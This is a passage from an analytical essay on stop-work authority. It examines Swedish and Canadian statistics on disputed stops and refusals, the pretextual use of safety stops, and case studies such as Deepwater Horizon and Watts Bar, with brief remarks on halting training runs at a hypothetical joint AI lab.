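When a Swedish employer disagrees with a safety representative's decision to stop work, it calls in the Work Environment Authority (Arbetsmiljöverket). The authority's annual report, *Årsredovisning 2025*, gives the number of these cases for five years. It also counts the requests representatives made under a different section of the law, which lets them ask the authority to act on a hazard without stopping work.

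| | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disputed stops | 103 | 103 | 90 | 76 | 112 |
| Disputed stops related to COVID-19 | 30 | 4 | Not listed | Not listed | Not listed |
| Inspections that followed | 62 | 47 | 39 | 31 | 51 |
| Requests for action without a stop | 606 | 485 | 523 | 424 | 469 |

The 2025 figure is the highest of the five and nearly 50% higher than the 2024 figure. But the 2024 count was low, and the numbers are small enough that a few dozen more cases can look like a surge. Without the pandemic cases, the counts are 73, 99, 90, 76 and 112, with no steady trend.

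Union figures in Arbetsmiljöverket's *Återrapportering av regeringsuppdraget om att fler ska vilja engagera sig som skyddsombud* (2024), a report on how to recruit more safety representatives, add up to 95,977 representatives. The total is approximate, because Sweden closed its official register in 2008 and more than half of the count comes from a newspaper's survey of unions. If that total is right, there were about 1.2 disputed stops per 1,000 representatives in 2025, and a representative serving the usual three-year term would have roughly a 1 in 290 chance of calling a stop that the employer disputes. Even if the true number of representatives were half as large, disputed stops would still be rare.

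Disputed stops also take up little of the authority's time. Its inspectors carried out 28,531 inspections in 2025, and only 51 followed a disputed stop. In many cases the authority got the two sides to agree on a solution, so it neither inspected the workplace nor issued a decision. In others it decided from documents and telephone calls.

The Swedish figures can't be used to calculate a false-stop rate, because the annual report does not give the share of stops that the authority upheld. Even if it did, the cases that ended in agreement would be hard to classify. An employer that fixes a problem after a call from the authority has presumably accepted that something needed fixing, but no official has ruled that the danger was real. The figures do show that employers rarely object strongly enough to call the authority, although calling takes little effort and could get the work restarted within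 a day or two.

Health care and social services accounted for 36 of the 112 stops in 2025, education for 19 and transport for 12. The most common reasons were threats and violence, and problems with the indoor environment. A dispute over whether a patient will attack someone is harder to settle than one over a missing guardrail, because the inspector has to predict what a person will do instead of checking equipment.

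Representatives asked the authority to act, without stopping work themselves, about four times as often as they called a stop that ended in a dispute. They may have been showing restraint or just following the law, which generally allows a stop only when the danger is immediate and serious. Either way, the pattern doesn't suggest that they enjoy stopping work.

Disputed stops appear to be few compared with the harm that stops exist to prevent. Swedish employers reported about 24,500 deaths, serious injuries and dangerous near misses in 2025, more than 200 for every disputed stop. Most probably came without a warning that a representative could have acted on. But if one in a hundred had such a warning, there were about 245 missed stops, more than twice the number of disputed ones. This doesn't prove that Swedes stop work too rarely, because nobody knows how many stops employers accepted without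 a dispute.

### Canada's 80 percent

Canada, unlike Sweden, has published the number of work refusals that officials upheld. The Canada Labour Code covers about 1.25 million people in the federal public service and in industries such as railways, airlines, banking and telecommunications. These workers may refuse work that they reasonably believe is dangerous. If the employer and the workplace safety committee can't settle the matter, a federal officer investigates and rules on whether there is a danger.

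In 2013 the Canadian government used these rulings to argue for a narrower definition of danger. Labour Minister Kellie Leitch said that officials had found no danger in more than 80 percent of refusals between 2000 and 2010, even after appeals, according to the trade magazine OHS Canada. A government consultation paper gave the same share for 2003 to 2013, the law firm Lavery reported in *Notice to employers under federal jurisdiction* (2014). Leitch said these cases strained resources and kept officers from preventive work.

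The old definition covered any existing or potential hazard that could reasonably be expected to cause injury or illness, whether or not the harm appeared immediately. The new one required "an imminent or serious threat to the life or health" of the person exposed. "Serious" is as hard to define as "significant", a word that the US offshore regulator and Virginia Mason both decided not to use. Walter Manning of Unifor, Canada's largest private-sector union, predicted in the Senate of Canada's *Proceedings of the Standing Senate Committee on Social Affairs, Science and Technology* (2013) that workers and supervisors would argue over whether a problem counted instead of fixing it.

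The bill also lengthened the process. Before an officer could get involved, the employer had to investigate and write a report, the safety committee had to do the same, and the employer had to give its final decision in writing. The minister could decline to investigate refusals that seemed trivial, frivolous or vexatious. The changes took effect on October 31, 2014.

The table shows the rulings for five fiscal years, which run from April to March. The data come from Employment and Social Development Canada's *Evaluation of the Occupational Health and Safety Program*, a review by the department that enforces the code.

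| Fiscal year | Danger | No danger | Share with no danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2011–12 | 35 | 73 | 68% |
| 2012–13 | 32 | 86 | 73% |
| 2013–14 | 31 | 65 | 68% |
| 2014–15 (new definition from October) | 22 | 56 | 72% |
| 2015–16 | 4 | 17 | 81% |

In the three full years before the change, officers found no danger in about 70 percent of cases, rather than the government's 80 percent. The longer period behind the government's figure, or its treatment of appeals, may explain the difference. At the 70 percent rate, officers were upholding nearly one refusal in three when the government argued that workers were confused about what danger meant.

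### Why "no danger" does not mean bad faith

Some supporters of the bill linked the 80 percent figure to abuse. A government MP cited it right after calling for rules clear enough that workers and employers "do not abuse them", according to openparliament.ca (2013). John Beckett, who spoke for large employers in transport and communications, told the senators that the labor department had said the change was a way to get rid of "vexatious and frivolous complaints". An official defending the change was more careful, saying in remarks published by openparliament.ca that the 80 percent "weren't deemed illegitimate" and that the decisions had found only that there was no danger.

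An officer can find a hazard and still rule that there is no danger. Under *Definition of "Danger"* (2014), guidance that the department issued with the new definition, officers are to refer hazards that fall short of the definition back to the workplace. In the House of Commons' *Evidence* (2013), a transcript of a hearing on the bill, an MP asked in how many "no danger" cases officers had still ordered improvements or obtained a promise to make them. The officials couldn't say, because their data did not link the two. They agreed that some of these workplaces might have contained hazards. So nobody knows how many of the 80 percent were false stops, meaning cases where officers found nothing wrong.

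We should also expect many honest stops to turn out to be unjustified. In the threshold model with no penalty, only about one stop in seven was justified, and stopping was still worthwhile. Canadian officers upheld about 30 percent of refusals. The consequences of refusals and accidents differ between workplaces, so this comparison can't show that Canadian workers got the balance right. But sensible caution could easily lead to 70 percent of refusals not being upheld.

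The cases that reached an officer were also the ones that employers had already rejected. Beckett estimated that supervisors settled perhaps 99 percent of refusals on the spot, for example by replacing a broken light or seat belt, and said that nobody recorded them. Manning put the number that reached officials at about 1,000 in ten years, of which about 800 would have ended in a finding of no danger. If Beckett's guess is right, workers refused about 100,000 times, and officials rejected 0.8 percent of those refusals. If supervisors settled only 95 percent, the share rises to 4 percent. Some supervisors may have given in to get the work moving, so a few of the unrecorded refusals were probably groundless too. Even so, the 80 percent figure is weak evidence about refusals in general, because it leaves out nearly all the successful ones.

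The government had a better argument about officers' time. It had about 80 officers for the whole country, and Kin Choi, a senior labor official, said they sometimes had to travel in the middle of the night to deal with a refusal. He put the workload at 150 to 200 cases a year (openparliament.ca), which is more than the number of rulings in the table. Research that the department cites found that each preventive inspection avoided an average of 0.33 disabling injuries the next year, so needless trips could lead to more injuries if they took time away from inspections.

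But refusals were too few to take much time away from prevention. In 2011–12, officers completed 2,653 preventive inspections and ruled on 108 refusals. Even if each refusal took five times as long as an inspection, refusals would have taken only about a sixth of the total time spent on both.

### After the definition changed

The number of rulings fell by 73 percent in 2015–16, the first full year under the new rules. Compared with 2013–14, findings of no danger dropped by 74 percent and findings of danger by 87 percent, from 31 to 4. Officers therefore upheld a smaller share of refusals. That share should have risen if the changes had mainly screened out groundless refusals.

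With only 21 cases left, the lower share could be due to chance. The drop in findings of danger is harder to attribute to chance, but it has several possible explanations. Safety committees may have fixed real dangers sooner, as the government hoped. Officers may have seen the same hazards as before but found that they no longer met the definition of danger. Or workers may have given up when they saw how many steps the process involved. The department collected no data that could identify the cause, and it did not track the cases that workplaces settled themselves.

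Injury figures don't help much either. The rate of disabling injuries rose from 1.79 to 1.85 per 100 full-time workers in 2015, but the department attributed most of the rise since 2011 to a change in how one industry reported injuries.

The promised increase in prevention also did not appear at first. Officers completed 1,465 preventive inspections in 2015–16, 45 percent fewer than four years earlier. Prevention may have improved later, since Employment and Social Development Canada's *Evaluation of the Occupational Health and Safety Program, 2026* (2026) reports that preventive work made up 65 to 70 percent of officers' activities from 2016 until the pandemic, above the target of 60 percent. The evaluation has no table of refusals, so it doesn't show whether they stayed as low as in 2015–16. It reports that formal safety complaints, which go through a separate process, rose from 146 in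 2016–17 to 568 in 2023–24. Some workers may have complained instead of refusing, although new rules on harassment and violence also encouraged reporting during those years.

The change may have discouraged refusals without the government intending it. The Canadian Union of Public Employees published *You still have the right to refuse dangerous work* because, it wrote, some employers were reading more into the new definition than the government did. The government insisted that workers had lost no rights, but a worker who hears otherwise from a supervisor may never learn this and will act as if the right were gone.

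### What low counts can hide

Low numbers of stops and refusals could mean that people use their rights sparingly, that workplaces are safe, or that people are afraid. Canadian unions argued strongly that people are afraid. Manning said workers were reluctant to refuse even plainly dangerous work because they feared retaliation, despite the law against it. He cited the railway CP Rail, where 2,000 Unifor members had taken only two refusals to the government so far in 2013, and officers ordered the company to stop the dangerous activity both times. Two cases are very few, and a union chooses its own examples. Still, we would expect officers to uphold every refusal if workers refused only when they were almost certain of the danger, and workers who wait that long will miss many real hazards.

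Workers' fear of being disciplined for refusing unsafe work has some basis in research. In *When Can an Employee Refuse Unsafe Work and Expect to Be Protected*, Harcourt and Harcourt (2000) examined 272 decisions by Canadian arbitrators and labor boards about workers disciplined for such refusals. The workers had to meet many rigid conditions to win protection. Harcourt and Harcourt concluded that the boards treated the right to refuse as secondary to management's right to run the workplace and expect obedience.

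These cases are not typical, because most refusals presumably lead to no discipline, and those that do may be the weakest. The decisions are also more than 25 years old. But they show that Canadian workers who used their right to refuse faced a real chance of punishment if a board later disagreed with how they had used it. The low Canadian counts therefore don't show how many refusals there would be if workers were fully protected.

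Sweden comes closer to that test, because its representatives are not liable for losses caused by a stop. Even there, the authority's recruitment report, which drew on focus groups with 54 people from unions and employers' organizations, describes fear as an obstacle. Participants from the blue-collar unions said that workers hesitated to become representatives because they might fall out with managers and colleagues, and that the role could seem risky to someone without a permanent job. If the people most afraid of conflict never take the role, those who do should be bolder than average. The small number of disputed stops is then stronger evidence that representatives don't overuse their power, but it is less reassuring about workplaces where nobody volunteers.

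Some workers also don't know that they can refuse unsafe work. In a 2025 survey for the latest Canadian evaluation, only 65 percent of employees knew. Everyone surveyed had already contacted the government with a complaint or question, so awareness among other workers could well be lower. Nobody can count how often people would have stopped work if they had known they could, and a promise not to punish them would make no difference until they heard about the right.

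### Evidence of pretextual stops

People may still misuse safety stops. Beckett, who had handled refusals for 25 years under both federal and provincial law, told the senators that frivolous refusals were more common in the federal system. He spoke for employers and gave no figures, but he had seen far more refusals than most people in the debate.

A clearer example is a 2019 federal ruling on a longshore worker who refused to work at a bulk terminal because the gangways did not meet the required standard. According to OHS Insider's *OHS Work Refusals Response Compliance Game Plan*, a guide for employers, the worker was a union representative and safety committee member who had lost patience with the company's slow progress on gangway safety. The decision-maker found that the worker was pursuing a "hidden agenda" rather than responding to an immediate danger.

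The worker in this case refused in order to get safer gangways, not for money or revenge. The refusal was still pretextual, because the worker claimed an urgency they did not feel. A penalty would discourage people from exaggerating the urgency of a hazard, but it might also remove one of the few ways to hurry an employer who keeps putting off repairs.

Ontario's rules show how a law can deter bad-faith refusals without punishing honest mistakes. According to an archived guide from the province's Ministry of Labour, employers may not punish a worker for a lawful refusal, but this protection does not cover refusals made in bad faith or continued after an inspector has ruled against the worker. A worker who is honestly mistaken therefore risks no punishment before the ruling, and knows after it that continuing to refuse is unprotected.

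The most prominent official finding of misuse comes from Australia's construction industry. In 2003 a royal commission under Terence Cole, a former judge, reported that building unions had used safety issues as a weapon in industrial disputes. This is stronger evidence than employers' complaints because Cole could compel testimony. The main construction union dismissed the inquiry as a one-sided political attack and argued that deaths on building sites were the real scandal. The finding shows that some safety stops were pretexts, but because the inquiry was looking for misconduct, it can't show what share of all stops were.

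Australia's parliament responded in 2005 by requiring building workers who defended a stoppage on safety grounds to prove that they had acted on a reasonable concern about an imminent risk. The rule makes it harder to use safety as an excuse, but it also exposes honest workers to penalties when the evidence disappears, for instance because someone tightened a loose scaffold before an inspector could photograph it. In the threshold model, the rule raises the chance of a penalty for both pretexts and honest mistakes.

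In the Australian cases and the gangway case, the people behind the stops were acting for a union or at least held a position in one. A union bargains with the same employers repeatedly and can gain a great deal from a well-timed delay, while a lone worker who halts a job usually gains nothing beyond safety. The members of a joint AI lab would also bargain with one another repeatedly, so the record of organized labor is a better warning about their behavior than that of individual workers.

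Counts could help detect this kind of misuse if officials published them in more detail. Pretextual stops should cluster around contract negotiations, when leverage is most valuable, whereas the timing of real hazards should be mostly unrelated to bargaining. Neither the Swedish nor the Canadian figures include the dates needed to check this.

Even a well-documented stop can be hard to classify. At Hanford, a former plutonium production site in Washington State, workers manage underground tanks of radioactive and chemical waste. In July 2016, after dozens of workers sought medical checks for possible exposure to vapors, a council of unions ordered a halt to work at the tanks and demanded that everyone there breathe from an air supply rather than through a filter. The contractor said its monitoring had not found harmful vapor levels but agreed to provide the air.

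A skeptic could point out that the unions used a stop to win a lasting change in working conditions, which is what people fear workers will do when they use safety as a pretext. The unions could reply that the change was the remedy for the hazard. Measurements did not settle how dangerous the vapors were, because a short burst can pass between samples. In 2018 the federal government settled lawsuits over the vapors brought by Washington State, a union and a watchdog group, and agreed to keep protections in place while it tested a way to destroy the fumes. The settlement did not decide whether the tanks had been as dangerous as the unions believed, so the stop still can't be labeled justified or false.

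## Why people who may stop often do not

Official counts leave out everyone who saw a hazard and kept working. To find out why people keep working, researchers have to ask them, watch them on the job, or reconstruct what they did before an accident. Some workers say they fear reprisal, while others say that stopping achieves nothing because somebody will have to do the same job tomorrow in the same conditions.

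### Three studies of stopping work

*We can stop work, but then nothing gets done* (Weber, MacGregor and colleagues, 2018) reports on ten focus groups with workers in the liquefied petroleum gas industry. Participants found a written authority to stop useful because they could point to it as their reason. They also described many other influences on whether they stopped, including fear of how others would respond, disagreement about the risk, doubts about their own credibility, and job security. Support from managers and teammates made stopping easier.

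A focus group can collect only what people remember and are willing to tell their colleagues. David Provan, one of the researchers, acknowledged in "How are stop work decisions made?", an episode of the podcast *The Safety of Work*, that his team never watched anyone decide to stop.

For *Deciding to stop work or deciding how work is done?* (Havinga, Bancroft and Rae, 2021), Jop Havinga spent three months inside a water utility and rode along with six crews who repaired burst mains, leaking pipes and broken valves. Some crews were a single operator with a truck, and others were two people with an excavator. The single operators handed over at least part of almost half their jobs to another crew, sometimes after only looking at the site. The two-person crews also handed over jobs they had not started, but never left one half-finished. On more than half the days Havinga observed, a crew stopped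 at least one job.

The crews' reasons for handing jobs back were mostly practical. Another crew had better equipment, the job needed more people, or the work would run past the end of the shift. Some repairs would have cut off water to many homes around dinner time. The crews called the dispatchers, explained what the job needed and moved on, and nobody asked them to justify the decision. Operators also knew of colleagues who had stopped because they were tired and had not been punished. New recruits swapped advice about which jobs to hand back and treated this as part of learning the trade.

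The company's safety checklists had much less effect. Five of the six crews said that at least one list they had filled in that day contained items nobody could comply with. Some ticked these items anyway, some left them blank and some put a cross beside them, but they all did the work in much the same way. Stopping seemed pointless to them because the next crew would have the same tools and the same list.

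Havinga saw only one stop he could trace to a checklist. An operator found that a job was inside a rail corridor, where the rules required an observer from the railway, and called the dispatchers to arrange one. The operator knew the rule by heart and never opened the list. Unlike the checklist items that were impossible to meet, this requirement could be met with some planning, so stopping meant a crew would later do the job more safely.

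Crews were more reluctant to stop when a customer had no water, when they had already dug a hole that could endanger passersby, or when no replacement crew was free. Crews at the most remote depot talked most about the burden on colleagues, probably because they were more likely to hear what happened after a job was cancelled. Workers in the RAD Group's poll, described earlier, had a similar concern. According to Safety+Health, some knew that another department would have to speed up if theirs slowed down.

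Havinga and colleagues counted every case in which a crew considered or chose not to finish a job at the planned time with its usual people and equipment. That includes postponing a noisy repair until morning, so the share of jobs handed over is not a rate of safety stops. The study also covered only six crews at one company, and local supervisors chose which teams Havinga visited. He accepted on The Safety of Work that some decisions to stop are difficult, but argued that employers overlook the easy ones and could make more decisions easy by organizing the work differently.

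The master's thesis *Why Formal Stop Work Schemes Do Not Work* (Greenshields, 2017) comes closer to the usual explanation, which is fear. Greenshields interviewed six people with experience in hazardous industries in western Canada. They thought formal schemes were well meant but counterproductive, because a stop led to bureaucracy and possibly a reprimand. In practice, workers protected one another by quietly telling a colleague that he was standing in the wrong place. This seemed to work better than the formal scheme, but it was still risky because the company might record the episode as a near miss. Where that happens, workers have a reason to keep their warnings out of the records, and a low count of formal stops can hide many informal ones.

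### Fear and futility

These studies conflict less than they seem to. The water crews had little reason to fear punishment, so their behavior shows what still holds people back when fear is mostly gone, but not how they would act under a manager who disciplined them for every cancelled job. Greenshields's interviewees expected trouble from formal stops and avoided them.

The threshold model can accommodate both obstacles. It assumed earlier that a stop prevents all the harm, which is untrue if the next crew takes over the same job in the same conditions. Let s be the share of the expected harm that a stop actually prevents. Carrying on still leads to an average loss of ph. Stopping now costs c and leaves (1 − s)ph of the danger in place, so without a penalty it is worth stopping when

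p > c / (sh)

If the harm is 100 and stopping causes a loss of 5, a stop that removes the whole danger is worthwhile once the probability of harm exceeds 5 percent. That threshold rises to 50 percent if the stop removes only a tenth of the danger, and if it removes none, stopping is never worthwhile. Futility can therefore deter people more than a penalty does, since the penalty of 20 from undiscerning reviewers raised the threshold only to 15.7 percent when stops were fully effective.

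The two obstacles also make each other worse. When a stop removes only a tenth of the danger, the same penalty raises the threshold for stopping from 50 to 94 percent, as it did for the operator who bore only a tenth of the harm. An employer with both problems could abolish the penalty and still see few extra stops, because most hazards don't look 50 percent likely in advance. It might then wrongly conclude that the penalty hadn't mattered.

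Havinga and colleagues recommend letting crews refer a dangerous job to others, such as a specialist team, and describing alternatives in the procedures. They are skeptical of assertiveness training. In exercises, such training has made people more willing to challenge superiors, but a review Havinga co-wrote did not find that the broader programs that include it improve safety.

The United Steelworkers, a North American union, defines stop-work authority as a right to stop unsafe work until the potential hazard has been thoroughly investigated and abated (Sallman and Engler, 2022, *Bargaining for Stop Work Authority to Prevent Injuries and Save Lives*). Because this right includes fixing the hazard, a worker covered by such an agreement has more reason to expect that a stop will change something. Investigating and fixing the problem would also matter at a joint AI lab, where a halt would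 prevent little if the lab resumed the same training run a week later without having learned or changed anything.

### Workers who are easy to replace

Fear is most prominent in studies of people who could lose their jobs easily. *Silica Hazards in Engineered Stone Countertop Production* reports on workers in Los Angeles who cut engineered stone, whose dust can destroy the lungs. Some said that employers had threatened them with dismissal or deportation when they asked for safer conditions. One worker recalled a colleague from Guatemala who said the company should give them masks. About a week later, the worker heard a secretary say that such people would agitate the others. The colleague was fired, which could discourage other workers from speaking up.

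But 11 of the 20 workers said they felt powerless because their employer didn't care about safe practices. An indifferent employer makes speaking up futile even if it never punishes anyone, though these workers often faced threats as well.

In *A qualitative investigation of Hispanic construction worker perspectives*, workers feared being fired, or not being called for the next job, if they complained about a ladder or other unsafe conditions. One worked for three days with an injured hand because a supervisor had told him he would be laid off and replaced if he didn't want to work. Competition added to the pressure, since a worker who refused to climb a bad ladder could expect someone else to climb it. This is another way refusing can seem futile, because the danger remains and a colleague faces it instead.

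Recent immigrants to Canada described similar fears in *Occupational Health and Safety Vulnerability of Recent Immigrants and Refugees*. Most said they did not speak up about hazards or did not know what to do when asked to do something unsafe. Temporary workers worried that their contracts would not be renewed. One participant feared that causing trouble at one company would make it harder to get hired at another. A law against retaliation does little to ease that fear, because a worker can rarely prove why a different employer did not hire them.

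People can also start to refuse and then give way without open conflict. *A qualitative exploration of work-related head injury* describes an immigrant tradesman who said no when his supervisor told him to work at height, because it wasn't his job. The supervisor told him to "just go there". A school employee injured by a tetherball, a ball on a rope tied to a pole, asked her supervisor to have the tetherballs removed. The supervisor ignored the request, and she was injured the same way again.

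These studies rely on small groups of volunteers, and some of the studies recruited people because they had been hurt. They can't show how common such fear is, and a worker's account of why a colleague was fired may be wrong or incomplete. They are better evidence of how this fear works. A single dismissal can frighten a whole workshop, and the threat of being fired works best on people with few other ways to earn a living.

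The RAD Group's poll reached far more people, but the magazine that reported it gives neither the wording of the question nor a percentage for each reason. The published result therefore doesn't show what share of workers fear retaliation.

### Pilots who land anyway

Airline pilots have more security than countertop workers, and their employers commonly promise not to blame them for abandoning a landing. Pilots are supposed to break off the approach and go around if the aircraft is too fast, too high or otherwise unstable below a set height, but they rarely do. The Flight Safety Foundation, a nonprofit, reported in 2017 that between 3.5 and 4 percent of approaches were unstable and that pilots went around in only about 3 percent of those cases.

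These figures are unusually informative because flight recorders capture an aircraft's speed and height whether or not the pilot responds. Airlines can therefore count the go-arounds that their rules required but pilots did not make, as researchers in the Australian hospital trial counted the emergency calls that should have been made but were not.

The foundation attributed the low rate largely to pilots who found the criteria unrealistic and managers who tolerated landings that broke them. A promise of no blame does little to persuade a pilot to go around if he or she believes the landing will be fine. Doing so also burns fuel, delays passengers and connecting flights, and may feel like admitting to having flown badly.

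Some of these landings were not missed stops in the sense used here. Most unstable approaches end safely, and a go-around has its own risks, so some pilots who continued may have judged correctly. The rule exists because a pilot close to the ground has only seconds to make that judgment, and a long run of safe landings can easily make pilots overconfident. Still, the figures are strong evidence that stops can be very rare even under a no-blame policy.

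### Deepwater Horizon

On April 20, 2010, the Macondo well in the Gulf of Mexico blew out beneath the drilling rig Deepwater Horizon. The explosion and fire killed 11 people and injured 17, according to *Drilling Rig Explosion and Fire at the Macondo Well* (2016), a US Chemical Safety Board summary. BP was in charge of the well, and Transocean owned the rig and employed most of the drilling crew. Both companies had policies that allowed people to stop unsafe work.

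About five weeks earlier, surveyors hired by Transocean had asked the crew about safety. The presidential commission on the spill later reported that 46 percent of those surveyed felt that some of the workforce feared reprisals for reporting unsafe situations. The surveyors still found the rig relatively strong in many core aspects of safety management. The New York Times, which obtained the survey that July, reported that the fear seemed to come from decisions made in Houston rather than decisions made by leaders on the rig.

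The 46 percent agreed with a statement about other people's fear, though people often cite the figure as if nearly half the crew were afraid. If everyone on board knew of one nervous roustabout, all of them could truthfully have agreed. But frightened workers may find it easier to attribute fear to colleagues than to admit it themselves. The result shows that many people thought fear existed on the rig, though not how many would have hesitated to stop a job.

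A federal investigation panel concluded in 2011 that the crew's failure to stop work after several hazards and warnings had contributed to the blowout. The best-known warning came from a test of whether the well was sealed. The crew lowered the pressure in the well and watched for signs that oil or gas was pushing back. The drill pipe showed about 1,400 pounds per square inch, while the kill line, a separate pipe into the same well, showed none. The two readings should have matched. The people on the rig accepted a mistaken explanation for the difference, treated the test as a success and carried on.

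About an hour before the explosion, BP's supervisor on the rig discussed the test by phone with an engineer onshore, and neither of them stopped the job. CSB's *Macondo Investigation Report Volume 3* (2016) uses the conflicting pressures and this call as case studies in non-technical skills, which include noticing what is happening, making decisions and communicating.

Fear may have made people readier to accept a reassuring explanation, but the simplest account of the test is that they misunderstood what they saw. The surveyors had also warned that frontline crews were highly likely to be unaware of some hazards while believing they knew them all. Even a well-protected right to stop is useful only to someone who suspects that something is wrong. In the model, p was too low because the crew had misread the evidence, and removing a penalty would not have raised it.

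The disaster led regulators to require stop-work programs offshore. CSB's *Macondo Investigation Report Volume 4* (2016) calls the new rules on worker participation insufficient and notes that they don't provide for safety representatives elected by workers. It also examines how stop-work authority affects workers' liability. Havinga and colleagues are similarly concerned that these policies often oblige people to stop work, which gives the employer a way to hold them accountable after an accident.

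At a 2018 workshop on offshore safety, one speaker argued that workers should help shape the entire safety system, from engineering design to accident investigation, and not just have a right to refuse unsafe work (National Academies' *Barriers to Effective Worker Empowerment* (2018)). A worker who has helped plan a pressure test is more likely to recognize a bad result. Workers involved in planning could also help remove hazards before anyone has to halt an expensive operation.

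Accident investigations are seriously biased as evidence about stopping. They begin after a disaster, when investigators know which warning was real and can trace it to the person who let it pass. Investigators don't visit the rigs where a strange reading came from a faulty gauge, or count the halts that delayed work by a day and found nothing. A collection of their reports would therefore make almost any level of stopping look too low. Readers can learn from the reports why particular people carried on, but not how often people should stop.

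Workers may face obstacles to stopping work even when a written policy allows it. CCPS, an industry body for safety in chemical plants, describes a facility where operators could order an emergency shutdown without approval (CCPS, 2018). This authority was explicit in the training materials, and operators confirmed in interviews that they understood the procedure. An explosion still injured people and damaged property. CCPS's lessons from the case include management's failure to support the operators' authority and investigations that undermined the shutdown process.

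The Navy keeps review separate from punishment on its flight decks, but the chemical plant case shows that people may experience the review itself as punishment. An operator who expects days of hostile questions after a shutdown has a reason to wait for one more reading. Employers need to investigate stops to learn from them, and whether the investigation feels like punishment depends largely on whether the first question is about the equipment or the operator.

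### The chilled control room at Watts Bar

Watts Bar is a nuclear plant in Tennessee owned by the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal power company. On March 23, 2016, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission concluded in *Chilled Work Environment for Raising and Addressing Safety Concerns* that operators there did not feel free to raise concerns with management. They feared retaliation and thought that nobody was addressing their concerns.

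The NRC had started its review in late 2015, after receiving information from inspections and allegations. It had found no serious safety violations by the time it wrote the letter, but it was especially worried that people outside the control room were exerting undue influence over the licensed operators. The operators are responsible for running the reactor safely, while managers elsewhere have a schedule to keep.

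The outside influence was overt. *Request for Final Action* (2017), from TVA's inspector general, includes a review by consultants who read more than 400 interviews. One interviewee described a meeting of around 100 people about the plant's 2015 shutdown for refueling and maintenance. A member of the site's leadership asked whether anyone doubted that they could finish in 30 days, and told any doubters to leave. The interviewee and others took this to mean leaving the company.

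At the same meeting, an executive said that operators could no longer use their "pocket veto" and would have to follow the schedule. The phrase suggests management saw some of the operators' caution as obstruction. Management may occasionally have been right. The consultants were looking for a chilled environment, and their report has no count of how often operators had held up work for no good reason. But a threat to abolish the veto would discourage necessary delays as well as needless ones, and managers did not offer operators a protected alternative.

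In another account, a reactor operator questioned something he thought was unsafe. A manager answered that "the people who fire people with licenses" had ordered it. The operator took this to mean the site's leaders. The manager's answer suggested that he could be punished for asking, even though no rule at the plant allowed it.

A reactor startup on November 11, 2015, shows how such pressure can matter. According to the NRC, operators took out of service one system for draining cooling water and relied on another, called excess letdown, to control the water level in the pressurizer. This tank keeps the reactor's cooling water at the right pressure. The level quickly began to rise out of control. Nobody had confirmed that excess letdown could control it, but the shift manager, with input from the center coordinating the outage, had told the operators to proceed, the NRC found. The operators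 later had to act to stop the rise without an approved written procedure.

The NRC pointed out that the plant already had a rule telling operators to "stop when unsure" and not to proceed in the face of uncertainty. According to the NRC, TVA acknowledged that its staff had not been conservative enough, but argued that these passages were general guidelines rather than enforceable requirements. That is an awkward position for an employer, because an operator who relies on a guideline has only weak grounds for refusing a manager's direct order.

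By the plant's own standard, someone should have stopped the startup. It is less clear that fear was the reason no one did. Operators may have trusted the people in the outage center, or expected the excess letdown to work. The interviews make fear plausible, but they describe the plant's general atmosphere and don't establish why each person in the control room went along that day.

### Measuring fear among frightened people

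Watts Bar also shows a problem with using surveys to measure fear. In a 2013 survey, the plant's environment for raising concerns ranked in the bottom tenth of the industry. Staff added 1,203 comments, 82 percent of them negative, but only 14 were about retaliation and 11 about fear of it. Someone who looked only at how many comments mentioned retaliation, about 2 percent, might dismiss the problem.

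People who fear retaliation have good reason not to say so. According to TVA OIG, after seeing one set of survey results, a senior leader told a manager to discipline a subordinate for letting his staff answer as they had. When investigators later tried to interview people at random about the chilled environment, some instrument technicians refused to talk. One turned his badge around so that nobody could identify him as having declined. A survey in such a workplace will probably understate fear, unless people exaggerate it to get back at an unpopular manager.

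Answers also depend on what the survey asks. In 2016, after the NRC's letter, 55 percent of maintenance workers said they could report problems without fear of retaliation, but only 36 percent felt free to report them, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Watts Bar Lacks a Proper Safety Culture*. If the same workers answered both questions, at least 19 percent did not fear retaliation but still did not feel free to report problems, and a manager who asked only about retaliation would have missed them. Some may have thought that reporting was useless.

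TVA at first blamed mainly poor communication. It told the NRC that the problem was confined to a small part of the operations department, and listed 51 actions in response. The inspector general's consultants disagreed. They found distrust throughout the site and evidence of harassment and retaliation in several departments. They also doubted that the actions would last, because TVA had made similar promises after an NRC order in 2009. TVA objected to the consultants' methods but accepted that the environment was chilled and that management had helped create it.

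NRC inspectors then reached some of the same conclusions. In September 2016 they saw improvement in the conditions that had prompted the letter, but found weaknesses in other departments. In March 2017 they reported that TVA had failed to carry out parts of the 2009 order and had given them inaccurate information about it. After mediation that June, the NRC issued another order with a long list of corrective actions, according to the Southeast Compact Commission's *Public Meeting Held re Safety Concerns at Watts Bar Nuclear Power Plant*. TVA was still reporting on its progress in October 2018.

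Meanwhile, staff kept going to the regulator, the NRC, which received 34 allegations about Watts Bar in 2016, more than about any other US plant. The pace nearly doubled in the last four months of the year. The inspector general took this as a sign that people still didn't trust internal channels. Staff may also have become bolder after seeing the NRC act on earlier complaints.

TVA's Sequoyah plant is a rough comparison because it had the same owner and regulator. TVA OIG reported that operators interviewed there generally felt free to raise concerns without fear of retaliation. Since the formal protections were the same at both plants, this suggests that local managers matter a great deal. But Sequoyah had 18 allegations in 2016, the second most in the country, so either its problems lay outside the control room or the interviews missed something.

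In November 2020, almost exactly five years after the startup, the NRC fined TVA $903,471 and cited two managers and a plant operator for their roles (NRC, 2020). The violations included failing to follow procedures and to document events properly. The regulator was penalizing people for carrying on, which should have the opposite effect to a penalty for stopping.

The threshold model suggests that penalizing people for carrying on only weakly pushes them to stop. If the crane operator is certain to receive a penalty of 20 for carrying on when the hazard is real, the harm from a wrong decision to continue rises from 100 to 120, but the threshold for stopping falls only from 5 to 4.2 percent. If undiscerning reviewers also impose the penalty of 20 for stopping, the threshold is 13.3 percent, still far above the original 5. The two penalties don't cancel out because the hazard is unlikely to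 be real at these odds, so an operator who carries on will usually avoid the penalty, while one who stops will usually turn out to have been wrong.

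## What states do when raising an alarm costs them

Operators at Watts Bar could take their fears to a regulator with power over their employer, but a government that suspects another of making nerve gas has no such authority to turn to. If it makes the accusation, it may lose allies or be accused in return. The best-documented case is a treaty right that closely resembles stop-work authority on paper, but no state has ever used it.

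### The challenge inspection

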